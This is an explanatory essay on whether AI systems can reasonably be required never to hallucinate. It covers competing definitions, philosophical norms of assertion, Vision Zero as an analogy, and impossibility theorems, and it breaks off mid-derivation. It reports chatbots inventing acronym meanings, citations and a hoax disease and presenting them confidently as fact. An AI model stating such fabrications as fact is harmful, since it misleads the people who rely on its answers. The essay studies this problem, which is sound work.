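# Is it reasonable to demand that AI systems never hallucinate?

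## What the demand is and what counts as a hallucination

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things in the same assured tone they use for true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?", and they report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the initials, and described it as a fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek said "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three names are invented. A diagram in the paper compares an invented answer with two better ones, "I don't know"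 and the Production Guild of Great Britain, a membership body for film and television workers.

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) cites chatbots that gave voters the wrong dates for early voting, and lawyers whom a court disciplined for filing case law that did not exist. Some people conclude that AI must never hallucinate, just as a lawyer must never invent a case. Whether that demand is reasonable depends a good deal on what counts as a hallucination and what they mean by "never".

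### How a false sentence comes to read like a true one

A language model writes one small piece at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one). The program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

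The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a huge collection of text. Nobody labels the sentences in that collection as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate.

A model given the opening "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" will very probably continue with a date, correctly spelled and in the usual format, because sentences like this one do. If Kalai's birthday appeared nowhere in the training text, the model can only guess which date, and 364 of the 365 possibilities are wrong. When OpenAI, where Kalai works, asked a widely used chatbot for his birthday and the title of his doctoral dissertation, it got three different answers to each question, all wrong. Later stages of training reduce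 such guesses but don't eliminate them.

Hallucinations are hard for readers to notice. People who speak fluently and in precise detail usually know their subject, while people who don't know tend to hesitate or become vague. A language model produces true and false dates by the same procedure, with the same grammar and precision. Norman and colleagues argue that readers therefore assume an expertise behind the text that may not be there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) draws the comparison that gave the phenomenon its name: a psychological hallucination feels like a real perception, and hallucinated text is likewise hard to spot at first glance.

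### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. At least four kinds of failure fit that description.

Some hallucinations are fabrications, in which the model invents a source, a quotation, a court case or an event. The three PGGB names are examples. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination test from Meta, gives another example, in which a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The model describes the shop as well known for its collection of novels.

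An AI system may also get a real thing wrong. In 2025 music publishers were suing Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over its use of song lyrics. One of Anthropic's experts cited an academic article in her report, and a lawyer at the firm Latham & Watkins had used Claude to format the citation. According to Fortune (2025), the link, volume, page numbers and year were correct, but the title and author were false. A lawyer for the publishers accused the expert of citing an imagined report, while Anthropic's side called the error an "honest citation mistake" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Admits AI Caused Miscite in Expert Report in IP Suit*, 2025). The article exists and the link led to it, so this was a mistake about a real item. Such a mistake can still be hard to tell from an invention. Reuters' *Anthropic's lawyers take blame for AI 'hallucination' in music publishers' lawsuit* (2025)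 describes the same error as a made-up title and made-up authors, and a reader who searched only for the title would have had good reason to think the article was invented.

Another kind of failure is citing a real source that does not adequately support the claim. Norman and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot who may vote in California. The chatbot answers and cites the California Secretary of State, but the cited page does not contain enough information to confirm the answer. The answer may be true, but the citation gives the reader a false reason to believe it.

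Finally, the model may repeat a falsehood that people made up. To see what chatbots would do with it, researchers invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly gives people sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time (Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*). Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

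These distinctions matter because the demand has a narrow form and a broad one. The narrow form is a zero-fabrication requirement, under which an AI system must never present invented content as fact, just as a lawyer must never invent cases. The broad form is "AI must never hallucinate" taken literally, which forbids all four failures. Under this standard, which is stricter than the one most people apply to lawyers, a system must also never garble a real reference, rely on a source that doesn't fully support its claim, or believe a bad source.

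### Why researchers dispute the definition

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning several times in less than a decade. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to mean a false statement about the world.

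*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical objection to the word "hallucination", which is that a person who hallucinates misperceives something, whereas a language model produces text without regard to whether it is true. In one survey cited in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication", though that leaves no separate name for errors in which the model invents nothing.

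Researchers also disagree about what to measure as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed just 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work did so. Kalai and colleagues avoid what they call "definitional tangles" by analyzing an abstract set of errors. They cite Kees van Deemter's *The pitfalls of defining hallucination* (2024) for one of the difficulties, that a single response can contain several vague claims.

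What a system must do to never hallucinate depends on how hallucination is defined. OpenAI defines it as any plausible falsehood, which would require a system to keep up with changes in the world. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false, since the Paris Games had already taken place, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with everything the model had access to.

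On their definition, output is a hallucination if it conflicts with the training data or with text the user supplied. This makes zero hallucinations easier to achieve in some cases and harder in others. A chatbot that repeats the bixonimania hoax is not hallucinating if the hoax was in its training data. But if a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination, although it is true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also defines hallucination in terms of training data, and can class a correct fact as a hallucination if the model learned it at the wrong stage of training.

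Norman and colleagues define hallucination most broadly, as an unqualified statement that an expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. They count a statement as unverified if it cites no source or an insufficient one. Read literally, this definition would make a chatbot's statement that Paris is the capital of France a hallucination if it cited no source.

Kim and colleagues, by contrast, count only confident errors as hallucinations. They class a wrong answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty, and argue that it is less dangerous because it warns the reader to check. The distinction is sensible, but it would let a model reach zero hallucinations by hedging every answer. Their labeling procedure is even looser than their definition. They put each question to a model in many wordings. If no wording produces the right answer but at least one produces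 an admission of uncertainty, they label the question as uncertainty, even when the model's answer to the original wording was confident and wrong.

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who studies automatic text generation, doubts that a yes-or-no definition of hallucination can work. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) quotes a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count the sentence about Thomas as a hallucination because, although every word is true, most readers will wrongly infer that he played for the Grizzlies. He also asks whether a tourist attraction 10 kilometers away is "close". Finally, he points out that some errors matter more than others, a difference that a rule of "never" ignores. If a summary of a medical consultation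 wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, while the same error about the patient's wife probably has no consequences.

Liu and colleagues make the most practical suggestion, which is that anyone measuring hallucinations should first say what counts as the truth. In their example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives, and it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies general question answering would call it correct. They can't say whether a system never hallucinates until they agree on whether to check its answers against the passage or the real world.

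Outright fabrications are much easier to classify. An invented court case is false, no training text or cited source supports it, and it appears in the model's output without qualification, so it counts as a hallucination under nearly every definition. This is an advantage of the zero-fabrication requirement over the broader demand, although someone would still have to rule on cases like the false title on a real article.

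### Abstention, coverage and calibration

A system can avoid giving a false answer by abstaining, which means declining to give a definite answer. A chatbot that had answered the PGGB question with "I don't know" would have abstained.

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and the older o4-mini on 1%, so their coverage was 48% and 99%. Any claim about a system's hallucinations needs to include its coverage, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate but would be useless.

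Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistics of weather forecasting, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is 50% confident in each answer and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but often wrong. Calibration provides a basis for deciding when to abstain.

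### What "never" can mean

The sentence "AI must never hallucinate" can express five different claims.

The demand can state an ideal for developers to work toward, in which case a system that falls short has broken no rule. It can set a condition for release, keeping a system off the market until it stops hallucinating, which requires a definition of hallucination and a test for it. It can also be a ground for blaming the maker, on the view that every hallucination is a moral failing of the company that built the system. But the maker does not always get the blame. In the music publishers' case, the lawyer who had used Claude told the court that her own firm was responsible, Reuters reports.

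Legal liability is separate from blame, because the law can make a company pay for a harm even if it took every precaution (strict liability). A company that advertises that its product never hallucinates has also made a factual claim, and customers may hold it to that claim whatever they think is reasonable to demand of AI in general.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it was working hard to reduce hallucinations further, and that they are not inevitable because a model can abstain. It also admitted there that "ChatGPT also hallucinates", and it kept offering ChatGPT to the public. The company thus accepts something close to the ideal but rejects the condition for release. A reader could agree with it on both points and still want it to compensate people who lose a job or a lawsuit because of a hallucination.

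Four positions dominate the argument over the demand. The first is that making things up breaks a duty to the people who rely on the answer, so no fabrication is acceptable. The second is that any system that answers a wide range of real questions will make some errors, whatever its makers do, and nobody should demand the impossible. The third is that a system may fall short of the right answer as long as it says when it doesn't know. The fourth is that AI should be held to the standard of human professionals, who aren't expected to be right every time. Courts and colleagues usually judge them by reasonable care, meaning the precautions a competent person would take.

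## The case for zero: making things up breaks a duty

People who want AI systems never to make things up usually accept that these systems will make other mistakes, just as a good lawyer sometimes misreads a statute. They think a lawyer does something worse when she cites a case that doesn't exist, because she has assured the court that it does without any basis. On this view, a company that offers the public a chatbot takes on the same obligation not to give baseless assurances.

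### What a speaker vouches for

Philosophers use the word "assertion" for stating that something is so, as in "John is in his office". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes several signs that people who assert something also present themselves as knowing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could well be true of someone. The first half implies that the speaker knows dogs bark, and the second half denies it. A listener may also ask "How do you know?", and the speaker can't reply that she never claimed to know. If she falls back on "I think so", she has replaced her statement with a weaker one.

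Timothy Williamson turned this observation into a rule, the knowledge norm of assertion:

One must: assert p only if one knows that p.

Here p is any statement. Williamson thinks this rule makes assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is. He compares someone who asserts without knowing to someone who gives an order without the authority. Nobody can know something false, so every false assertion breaks the rule, however good the speaker's evidence was.

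A true statement can also break the knowledge norm. Suppose someone holds one ticket in a huge lottery and announces before the draw that it will lose. She is almost certainly right, yet many people find the flat statement improper. Williamson's explanation is that she doesn't know the ticket will lose. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that guesses Adam Kalai's birthday correctly by luck. The knowledge norm is stricter here than a ban on hallucinations, which would allow lucky guesses.

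Many philosophers find the knowledge norm too strict. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that people sometimes assert what they don't know without deserving criticism in any relevant sense. She proposes that speakers may assert whatever it is reasonable for them to believe. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, also rejects the knowledge norm and proposes requiring justified belief instead. Under either rule, a speaker who had good evidence but turned out to be wrong has done nothing improper.

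Williamson's defenders answer that such a speaker broke the rule but has a good excuse. In *Objections and Replies*, Turri describes experiments on how ordinary people judge these cases. Participants read about Maria, a watch collector who keeps an extremely accurate but imperfect inventory. Someone asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Virtually all participants thought she should say yes when they were told the inventory was right, but the vast majority thought she should not when they were told it was wrong, even though her evidence was the same. In another study, participants chose what Maria should say when the inventory was wrong, and the most common answer was that she "probably" owns one.

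In a second story, Robert buys a coin that a dealer has altered to look like an 1804 silver dollar, and he tells his dinner guests that he owns one. Nearly everyone said Robert deserved no criticism. About half also said he had not made a false statement, even though he had. When asked whether he had "unintentionally" made a false statement, everyone said yes. Turri concludes that people deny the rule-breaking in such cases because they don't want to blame the person.

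These results are good evidence that people want assertions to be true, but weaker evidence for Williamson's norm, because a simpler rule, to assert only what is true, would explain the answers about Maria and Robert equally well. Other experiments by Turri bear more directly on knowledge. He found that judgments about what a speaker knew and what she should say usually went together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports a broader doubt about the comparison with chess. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, while philosophers still disagree about which rule governs assertion.

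The knowledge norm forbids garbled citations as well as invented ones, because both are false. It therefore supports the broad demand that AI never state a falsehood. The weaker norm of Lackey and Kvanvig better suits people who want to forbid fabrication but tolerate honest mistakes, because it requires only that a speaker have good reason to believe what they say. A lawyer who copies a wrong page number from a reliable database meets that requirement, while a lawyer who makes up a case violates both norms.

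This distinction is harder to apply to a machine. Suppose a chatbot's citations are correct 99 times out of 100, and the hundredth is to a case that doesn't exist. Anyone who knew the chatbot's record would have had some reason to believe that citation. A defender of zero can reply that a careful lawyer would look the case up rather than rely on the record. That reply works well for sources, which people can look up, but less well for the many facts that even careful people state from memory.

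The demand for zero is more modest than it sounds, because neither norm obliges anyone to make a statement. Maria could have kept the rule by saying "probably", and a chatbot can say that it found no case on the point. The rule also doesn't apply to fiction, because a novelist isn't asserting anything. Some philosophers think the standard varies among assertions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg holds that speakers often need knowledge, but that a reasonable belief may be enough where everyone present expects no more, as in a philosophy seminar. By that reasoning, a legal research tool would have to meet a higher standard than a chatbot used for brainstorming.

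### Who owes the duty

All these norms apply to speakers, and a chatbot may not be one. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that assertion is intentional, so if language models don't have intentions in the full sense, their output isn't really assertion.

In a 2024 article, researchers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit", a term the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They reasoned that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-sounding text. Either way, they concluded, it is indifferent to truth, so its correct answers are bullshit as much as its false ones. It seems odd to accuse such a program of breaking a promise to tell the truth.

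In *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), the political theorist Routledge replies that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. Someone rehearsing a play is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is hardly bullshitting. Routledge also thinks a model can track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning. In his longer paper, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies to the Glasgow researchers either missed their argument or answered only part of it.

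The compass comparison is a good reply to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't excuse the people who make the compass. If a company sold a compass that pointed south one time in fifty, people would hold the company responsible even though the needle can't intend to mislead.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, place the responsibility on the companies that provide the models. They say care is a human concept that nobody should attribute to a language model. If a model's output lacks care for the truth, they see its provider's decisions as the cause. They also think "bullshit" only partly describes current chatbots, because providers train them for accuracy among other things, so some human concern for truth affects the output.

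This answers the objection about intent, but it changes the duty. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* quotes a comparison with an airport loudspeaker: if an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why not when a computer does? Passengers sent to the wrong gate would complain to the airport in either case. But an airport knows which gate it means to announce, while OpenAI has never considered what PGGB stands for. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reject both the idea that a chatbot asserts things as a proxy for someone else and the idea that its assertions are merely a fiction. They propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how the ability to assert develops.

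If a chatbot is no proxy, its maker isn't the speaker either, and the knowledge norm can't hold the maker to each sentence the chatbot produces. The maker's duty has to concern the design, especially what the system does when it has nothing to support an answer. That duty might require that no fabrication ever gets through, or only that the company try hard enough to prevent fabrications. The argument from assertion doesn't establish which.

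### Small falsehoods in large numbers

Wachter and colleagues have a second reason for a duty, which concerns the effect of many small falsehoods on a society. They call the problem careless speech. By this they mean an answer to a factual question that an average user would reasonably take as true, and that has at least one of seven defects:

- It contains factual errors or inventions.
- It relies on sources from a single viewpoint.
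- It leaves out vital context.
- It gives no sign of uncertainty.
- It cites no sources.
- It cites references that the system did not draw on.
- It summarizes its sources inaccurately.

One of their examples combines several of these. In December 2023, they asked Bing, a search engine that used OpenAI's GPT-4, about the indictment of the former British prime minister Boris Johnson. Johnson had not been indicted, but Bing described a political scandal and linked to a Financial Times story about the recent troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump. Bing had mixed up facts about the two men.

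The immediate harm is that someone believes something false. Wachter and colleagues worry more about harm that accumulates. People repeat false statements and publish them, and developers then train new models on the published text. Models also tend to reproduce whatever their training data repeat most often, so minority accounts of history or science may gradually drop out of view. A chatbot that answered 100 million factual questions a day, and invented a detail in one answer out of 10,000, would still invent 10,000 details a day. Most of these would fall outside libel law and similar rules, which deal with serious harm to an identifiable person.

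This argument gives people who demand zero an answer to anyone who thinks a low error rate is good enough. But Wachter and colleagues predict harm without measuring it. They acknowledge that the effects are hard to quantify and that a full account of the communal harm was impossible when they wrote. Their argument also covers more than fabrication. They say the greatest danger lies in subtle inaccuracies and oversimplifications that can convince even experts, rather than in obvious hallucinations. A chatbot that never fabricated anything could still give one-sided answers.

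The proposed duty would legally require providers to minimize careless speech. It would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as specialized products. Providers would have to take steps to align their models with the facts, draw on diverse sources, report to public institutions on how they do this, and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. Wachter wants the duty to change companies' priorities. According to the University of Oxford (2024), she says current incentives favor reducing liability and maximizing profit over making the technology more truthful.

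Wachter and colleagues deliberately say "minimize", which is well short of "never". They think that language models inevitably produce careless speech because of how the models work, and that technical fixes can only partly reduce it. Removing it completely before release would require a complete and widely accepted body of truth to check answers against, and nobody has one. They add that reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular answer is careless, which would make a rule of zero hard to enforce. They also have little law to build on, since they found no general duty to tell the truth in EU law. The most promising precedent they found, a German ruling on Google's autocomplete suggestions, required the company to act only after it learned of a problem.

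Their duty therefore covers more than the zero-fabrication requirement but demands less. Someone who accepts everything they say about cumulative harm has a strong reason to want far fewer fabrications, but not yet a reason to demand zero.

### Zero as a goal

In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that in the long run nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Sweden has worked toward this goal for decades without reaching it. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* bases the goal on an ethical standpoint. It argues that people take it for granted that accidents in workplaces, on railways and in aviation should cause no deaths, and that roads should be no different.

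Vision Zero resembles the zero-fabrication requirement in two ways. First, its goal covers only deaths and serious injuries, because Trafikverket says accidents as such are not the main problem. The zero-fabrication requirement likewise singles out one especially bad kind of error and leaves the others to a different standard. Second, Vision Zero moved part of the responsibility for safety from road users to the people who design the system, such as road administrations and municipalities. Placing the duty on an AI company rather than on its users or its program is similar.

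Critics said that zero was impossible and, as Trafikverket's *How dreams can become reality* recalls, called it "an empty utopia". Trafikverket says that Sweden had made considerable progress 20 years later, but the agency is judging its own program, and progress toward zero doesn't refute the claim that Sweden would never get there. The philosophical version of the objection is that goals should be realistic, because a goal that nobody can achieve doesn't help people choose what to do. Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) examines this argument in *Utopian Goals*, then cautiously defends utopian goals. The argument is close to the principle that "ought implies can", on which the second position relies.

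Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, report that the most common criticism of the Swedish road safety policy is that it is irrational. In *When is a goal rational?* (2005), Edvardsson and Hansson judge goals by how well they help people get closer to the result they want, whether by guiding action, motivating it, or both. They propose that a goal should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating, each of which is a matter of degree. A goal is approachable if people can get closer to it, so Vision Zero can be rational on these terms even if Sweden never has a year without a road death.

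The goal of zero fabrication is fairly precise, because outright inventions are easy to classify and a written rule could settle borderline cases, such as a real article cited under a false title. The goal has no deadline, but neither does Vision Zero, which makes up for this with interim targets. An AI company could do the same.

A goal is evaluable only if people can tell how close they are to it. Road deaths are recorded, but nobody keeps a comparable record of fabrications, which are scattered across private conversations with users who often don't notice them. Testers can manage this problem for citations by checking whether each cited case exists. Invented events are harder to check, because the tester has to establish that something never happened. Sampling also can't prove that the rate is zero. If a tester checks 3,000 answers and finds no fabrications, the true rate could still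 be 1 in 1,000, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain none (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05). A tester can therefore show that a system is getting closer to zero, but not that it has reached it. That is enough for a goal, but it would be a serious problem for a rule that no company may release a system until it stops fabricating.

A system can clearly approach zero fabrication, because it can always decline to answer more questions. This is also the goal's weakness, since users want answers. Sweden could likewise end road deaths by closing its roads, but it wants people to keep traveling. Anyone who sets a goal of zero fabrication therefore has to state what share of questions they expect the system to still answer.

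Zero has an advantage over a percentage on the criterion of motivation. A company that aims for one fabrication per 1,000 answers can stop when it gets there, in effect accepting the fabrications that remain. If its goal is zero, it still has to fix those too. But a goal motivates only those who have adopted it. Wachter and colleagues argue that truthfulness is a secondary concern for companies that build models to maximize engagement and usability. If so, these companies would need outside pressure to take a goal of zero seriously.

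Zero fabrication is a rational goal on these criteria, provided that it comes with a requirement for coverage. This supports the demand as an ideal for developers. It doesn't show that each fabrication breaks a rule, or that systems which fabricate should stay off the market. Sweden kept its roads open after it adopted the goal of zero road deaths in 1997. Neri Marsili draws a similar distinction in the philosophy of assertion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that truth is the aim of assertion and not a rule for it. On his view, a false statement fails to achieve that aim, but the speaker may still have been entitled to make it.

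### Concealment and waste

A goal of zero could make companies less honest about their errors, because treating any fabrication as a failure gives them a reason to find fewer. A company could test its system on easy questions, classify fabrications as misunderstandings, or hedge every answer so that no claim counts as a statement of fact. This danger is probably greater for chatbots than for road safety, because an invented footnote is much easier to overlook than a death.

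The best protection is to have someone other than the company define and count the fabrications, and to keep the count separate from the penalties. Reporting to public institutions, as Wachter and colleagues propose, would help with the first. Separating the count from the penalties is harder to reconcile with a strict duty. Someone who believes that every fabrication wrongs the person who relied on it will want consequences for every fabrication, and those consequences give companies a reason to hide them. Williamson's distinction between breaking a rule and deserving blame offers a solution, because a company can report a fabrication and admit that it should not have happened without accepting that it was negligent.

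The other worry is wasting money, because the last few fabrications may be the most expensive to remove. Suppose a company can cut its fabrication rate from 100 per million answers to 10, and then to 1, at the same cost for each step. The first step prevents 90 fabrications per million answers and the second prevents 9, so preventing each fabrication costs ten times as much in the second step. The company might do more good by spending that money on reducing ordinary errors about drug doses than on eliminating inventions like the Storyhouse bookstore.

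But a goal of zero doesn't require a company to treat every fabrication as equally urgent. It can begin where people rely on the answers most, with legal citations and medical advice. Some of that work should be fairly cheap, since a program can check whether a cited case appears in a database before showing the citation. The objection does succeed against the view that a company must eliminate fabrication no matter what it has to give up. Kvanvig notes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides in the dispute over the norm of assertion accept that it can be outweighed, for instance when someone's life is at stake. That exception rarely excuses a chatbot that invents a court case, because it could nearly always have said that it didn't know of one.

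## The case against zero: some errors cannot be avoided

The argument against zero is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and a useful language model that never hallucinates is impossible. It follows that nobody has a duty to build one, so demanding one is unreasonable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that if hallucination is provably inevitable, developers should aim to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it.

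The word "useful" in the second premise rules out a program that always says "I don't know". Several theorems support this premise, but they often rest on stronger assumptions than the word "inevitable" suggests.

### An answer key that defeats every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Because truth in the real world is hard to define, they work in a "formal world" of all possible questions, each with exactly one correct answer. They define a language model as any computer program that takes a question and eventually gives an answer. They say a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, it still answers at least one question incorrectly.

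The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Make a list of all the models, counting each stage of a model's training separately, and a list of all the questions. Then write an answer key that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this:

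| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | yes |
| Answer key | no | yes | no |

An answer key can be written so that model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The same method works for an infinite list of models. If questions can have more than two answers, the key can also contradict several models on the same question, and then every model gets infinitely many questions wrong. Self-checking doesn't prevent this, because a model combined with its self-check is another program on the list.

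The weakness of this proof is that Xu and colleagues set the correct answers after seeing what the models answer, and choose them to contradict the models. Nobody can choose real facts this way, such as the capital of France. The theorem shows that for any model there is some possible set of truths that it would get wrong, but people who demand zero hallucinations want a model that is right about the actual truths. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the same kind of proof that every model will get some questions wrong, however large or well trained it is. But it acknowledges that the proof assumes the truth can be defined from outside the set of models.

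Xu and colleagues try to close this gap by naming real problems that are too hard for current models. One is to list every string of a given length that uses only two characters. For strings of 50 characters, the list has more than a quadrillion entries, and no current model could finish it. But a model that can't produce the list doesn't have to produce a false one. It can answer that the task is beyond its abilities, as Bowen Xu (2025) points out in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. OpenAI likewise treats "I don't know" as a valid answer when a model can't decrypt a message.

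Bowen Xu also objects that real questions and answers are limited in length. The number of possible questions is therefore finite, though enormous, and no model can get infinitely many of them wrong. He adds that real questions usually have more than one acceptable answer, since people can express the same meaning in many ways.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that learns about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a database it can consult. ChatGPT was already using search engines and calculators when they wrote, so this exception covers much ordinary use, although they leave open how well such help works on a large scale.

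### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Another reply is to accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a slightly stronger version of the diagonal theorem, in which every possible program errs infinitely often against a single answer key. They then prove that hallucinations can still be made as rare as anyone likes.

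These results are compatible because an infinite set of events can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. She might need 21 tosses, or 22, or any larger number, so there are infinitely many ways to need more than 20. The chance that she needs more than 20 is (1/2)²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Similarly, a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost nobody ever asks.

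The proof relies on a simple program called the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer in its training data, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank, which counts as an error. Very long questions are rare, and a large enough training set will include nearly all the short ones. If the answers in the training data are acceptable, the program's probability of error therefore falls below any chosen level, whatever the truth is and whatever people tend to ask.

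"Enough data" can be an absurd amount, because the requirement grows exponentially with question length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend using the Rote Memorizer in practice, and they show that no method can do much better without assumptions about language. They conclude that the diagonal argument can't explain why real chatbots hallucinate, so the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm.

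That is convincing as an explanation, but "negligible" still isn't zero, and rare errors add up over billions of answers. Suzuki and colleagues compare such errors to data compression, where engineers accept a tiny risk of losing information. They admit that what is acceptable depends on the application. Someone who believes that every fabrication wrongs the person who relied on it has no reason to accept the comparison.

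### Why pretraining produces false statements

Other theorems deal with ordinary facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone to make after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences like this one will nearly always write false ones, because no general pattern in language reveals what Wilkins had for lunch. The paper proves that a model which predicts text well enough must produce falsehoods of this kind at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors.

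Kalai and colleagues extended this result in their 2026 paper by comparing writing with a quiz. Half of the quiz consists of true statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of plausible false statements picked at random. The contestant has to mark each statement valid or invalid. A language model can take the quiz without further training, because it already assigns every statement a probability. It marks a statement valid if that probability is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is:

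error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are false, the quiz error rate is the share of the quiz the model gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks valid and their total probability in the source of the training text.

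The factor of 2 comes from the design of the quiz. Half of the quiz is false statements in equal shares, so each of the |E| false statements makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model marks one of them valid, it has given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the statement at least twice as often as the statement appears in the quiz. Marking true statements invalid is also linked to errors in what the model writes. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff about the same total probability as they have in the source text. If only a few of those statements are true, most of that probability goes to false ones.

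If a calibrated model has never seen a person's birthday, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the quiz. Its quiz error rate is therefore 1/2, and δ is zero, so its error rate when generating a birthday must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is about the same as for a random guess.

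To predict errors across all birthdays, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often such unknown people come up. They estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird will be a new species is roughly 20%. Likewise, the facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many facts are missing from it. The share of training examples that contain such facts is called the singleton rate.

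If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore be wrong in at least about 20% of its responses about birthdays. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

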